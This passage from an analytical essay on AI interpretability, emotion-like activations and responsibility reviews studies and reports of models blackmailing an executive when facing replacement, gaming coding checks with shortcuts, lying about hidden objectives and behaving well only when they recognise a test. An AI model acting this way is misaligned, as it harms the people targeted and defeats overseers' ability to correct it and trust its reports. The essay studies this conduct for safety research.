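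Zare accepts that the patterns affect behaviour, but wants a different kind of evidence before attributing the emotion to the system. The state would have to track the system's own history and circumstances in a way that human writing about emotions doesn't fully explain. One of Anthropic's examples is slight evidence of such tracking. During a long coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its allowance of text, which is a real limit on what the system can do. But people have written a lot about running out of time and money, so the model may just be applying what it learned from that writing.

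The patterns also mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent the widow's emotions and may return to Claude's own situation when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no continuous activity that amounted to Claude being in an emotional state. But a model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it could keep track of an emotion without representing it continuously. This would still differ from the resentment of a man who stays angry with his brother even while asleep, because a model without a separate memory retains nothing about that particular executive once the conversation is over.

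The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object for a different reason. They accept that an emotion may involve no feeling, racing heart or facial expression, so their objection can't depend on the view that every emotion is felt. They think emotions have two functions. One is to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the person. The other is to reorganise how the person responds, as when fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to run.

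On interpretation, they allow that Claude responds flexibly to context, as it did to the dose of Tylenol. But they doubt that a single consistent pattern for fear could be an emotion, because brain-imaging studies have found no consistent pattern for fear in humans. This objection seems weak, because averaging over 1,200 stories is bound to produce one pattern per emotion, however much the individual cases vary. And if emotions depend on their functions, as Goldenberg and Gross believe, the consistency of the underlying activity shouldn't matter much.

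Their point about reorganisation is stronger. They say that Claude's emotion patterns affect its output as any other feature of the context would, without narrowing its attention or changing its motivation for a sustained period. The experiments they discuss mainly measured what the model wrote and chose. But the model's fixed design doesn't rule out such changes, because a language model gives different weight to different parts of a text depending on what the text says. Researchers could check whether the model gives less weight to everything except the deadline when its desperation pattern is active, and for how long.

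If Díaz is right that to have an emotion is to regard something as relevant to one's motivations, Claude can be desperate about being replaced only if it has a motivation that replacement would frustrate.

### Hidden objectives

Researchers have deliberately built models that don't disclose their objectives. Marks and colleagues (2025) made one that exploits biases in the program used to score its answers during training, and conceals this. Because the researchers know the objective, they can test whether other people can find it.

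In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn that a model trained to say something false may not be hiding a true belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it is lying. But it may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing.

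They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One of them treats every user as female. When it is asked to translate a user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. But if it is asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then answers that it has no information.

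This model is more like a liar than like Ruth, and even lies of this kind are hard to detect without reading the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues tested three methods that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to certain answers. On models merely told to lie, these methods typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. On the specially trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Another AI system that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favored it because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

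They also think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. Such a model would be much more like Ruth. It would pass a perfect lie detector test, just as she would, so auditors would have to look for the goals themselves.

### What models know about themselves

If models could report their own tendencies accurately, it would be easier to interpret cases where they don't report one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six developers. They tested three of the models both with and without a short period of reasoning. They measured how often each model behaved in ways such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, lying under pressure or breaking a rule during a task. Then they asked the model to predict how often it would do these things in different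 situations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general. The largest models were also no better at identifying their own tendencies. But models reported less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent. Llama 3.3, for example, always answered 0% when asked how often it would give in to a user who objected.

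People seem to predict their own behaviour better than models do. The implicit bias tests differ too much from the tests of models to compare the numbers directly, but people's predictions of their own results contained at least some information specific to the person. Blandfort and Pawar found hardly any model-specific information in the models' answers, even for behaviour that varied a lot between models.

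Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 document describing the model's behaviour, says that the model is often precise about its own patterns. But Anthropic had given the model access to staff discussions about it before asking it to describe itself. Like Ruth after her friends showed her the tally, the model could have given an accurate description without any introspection.

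Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies, but a model might be better at reporting a state that is active at the time. According to Zare, researchers have inserted concepts into models' activity and found that some advanced models can sometimes report them. This ability is unreliable and depends on the wording of the question. So a model's claim to be desperate, or its failure to mention desperation, is weak evidence about whether such a pattern is active.

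### Looking inside or watching what it does

If self-reports are a poor guide to a model's goals, researchers can examine its internal activity or its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make a strong case that language models have internal representations. They argue that the models meet the conditions of each of several philosophical theories of what it is for one thing to represent another.

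Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, without being shown a board or told the rules. A separate program, called a probe, could still work out from the model's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They add that changing the states inside language models changes what the models write, so those states do more than carry information.

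They are much less sure that models have desires. On most theories, wanting something involves a stable disposition to bring it about, but a model may act very differently if someone slightly rewords its instructions. AI agents can now carry out long programming jobs, making plans and revising those that fail, but the user sets the goal and the agent usually keeps no memory of the job afterwards.

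Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the varied behaviour. The second reply needs careful testing, because almost anything a model writes could count as an attempt to please someone. It could end up like a psychoanalyst's theory that is confirmed whether the patient says "yes" or "no".

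Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that probes can't identify which kind of mental state a representation is. In court, a barrister may treat a client's innocence as settled without believing in it. A probe that found "innocent" represented as true couldn't distinguish this acceptance from belief. To tell them apart, you would change the evidence or the stakes and see whether the barrister still relied on the client's innocence.

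They recommend watching what a model does while varying its training, its standing instructions, the user's requests, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They don't dismiss the study of a model's internals, but think its behaviour should guide what we look for there.

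This is good advice, and it matches the tests that would show whether Ruth has a goal or a habit. But behaviour can mislead too, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Varying the setting helps only if some of the settings don't look like tests to the model, and finding out which ones do may require examining its internal workings.

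Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way through mazes to a target square. It always succeeded in the mazes where it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

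The model could see the whole maze, so it could see that there was no longer a door. A person who kept collecting useless keys might have an unconscious goal, but a habit or an association would explain the behavior just as well. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model's behavior resembles that of the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

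They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of each maze. The maps were blurry, especially about walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the map had been accurate. Someone who watched only the moves might have concluded that the model had stopped pursuing its target, when it may have been heading for the target's location on its map.

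However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity at a single stage of processing, its choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every stage at once. Nobody has yet shown that the maps caused the model's moves, though they are consistent with them.

### Translating activity into words

Probes can find only what researchers train them to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool that uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's activity into a few English phrases. The second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from those phrases alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds.

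The tool found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. AI auditors using it could also identify the hidden objective of the model built by Marks and colleagues without seeing the data behind it. Šekrst and Geld note that auditors with earlier tools had needed that data.

But Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction doesn't show that the English is true, because the phrases only have to pick out the right activity. Suppose a friend tells Ruth, "Think of what you feel when Colin's name comes up, which is resentment." She can find the feeling from the first half of the sentence, even if the second half is wrong. Similarly, the tool might describe some activity as occurring with words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" could be enough for a good reconstruction, whatever the activity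 is for.

Changing the activity is a better test of what it represents. In an earlier study, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the activity had been unrelated to the state, the answer should have stayed the same.

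Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know about this weakness and advise people to read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other means, as they did in their case studies. In one study, according to the description, the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, altered the model's activity to match, and got a line ending in "mouse" about half the time.

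Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers can check their findings against a hidden objective that somebody planted, but they have no such check for a released model. Even a successful intervention may leave the interpretation open. Making a test more realistic reduced the signs that Claude recognised it, but the activity might represent only that the text looked artificial, not that someone was testing the model. The tool can still be useful. If suppressing the activity made a model start cheating, its developers would learn something important, whether or not "it believes that this is a test" was the right description.

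Other tools are improving, including the J-lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that the original version averaged over many places in a text, some of which added a lot of noise. A new version learns to discard most of the unhelpful places and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary.

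The need for such tools is growing because models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has largely moved from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Some of Anthropic's monitors already rely on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

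### The model, its makers and its users

Suppose a company connects a model to its real email system, and the model blackmails an executive. People will ask whether the model is responsible, or only the people who built and used it.

On Semler's view, lacking feelings would not excuse the model if it could reason from the relevant facts. Levy's thesis is about awareness of what makes an act wrong, so even on that thesis, the model's failure to mention its desperation might not excuse it. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about the affair and the threat in its reasoning. In the coding test, it worked out that a shortcut would pass the checks without solving the problem. If writing such things down and acting on them is enough for access consciousness, the model has a weaker excuse than Ruth, who had no idea that she was treating Colin differently.

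Others think responsibility requires much more than this. Zare reports that the philosophers Constantinescu and Crisp deny that a robot could literally be virtuous, because it lacks the right feelings, choice and practical wisdom. Zare thinks a system has a character only if it has something at stake, a history that changes it, and a sense of itself that connects the two. For example, a robot has to stop when its battery runs out, whereas a language model can ignore a sentence saying its battery is low. Zare also cites Vallor and Vierkant, who worry about gaps in responsibility when systems act without the vulnerability that makes people accountable to one another.

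The blackmail gives some support to attributability, because it shows how the model tends to behave under pressure, and copies of it may do the same elsewhere. Zare, though, would say that a tendency like this falls short of character. Accountability, the other sense of responsibility, is harder to defend. The model would usually begin its next conversation with no memory of the executive, so an apology from it would mean little. Retraining might stop it from blackmailing anyone else, but that is more like repair than punishment.

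Its developers are easier to hold accountable, because they can remember, explain themselves and pay for the damage. They also have a duty to monitor the model, which it can't take over from them. Ruth should check her own behaviour when she has reason to suspect it, but models predict their own behaviour poorly, and only people with access to their internal activity can look there for warning signs. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in patterns such as "desperate" while a model is in use. It also warns against training models to suppress emotional language, since that might leave the patterns in place and teach the models to mask them. A developer that did so anyway would make its model look calmer but lose some of the best evidence that something was wrong.

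The company that used the model made choices too, by letting it read private emails and send messages without anyone checking them. If the company had been told about the 22% blackmail rate, it could hardly claim the threat was a surprise.

Sometimes neither the developer nor the user will have been careless, and the gap that worries Vallor and Vierkant would open in those cases. The executive would still have been harmed. British law can make Ruth's employer pay for discrimination it neither knew about nor approved of, and lawmakers could treat companies that deploy AI similarly. The executive could then get compensation before anyone had worked out whether the model was desperate.
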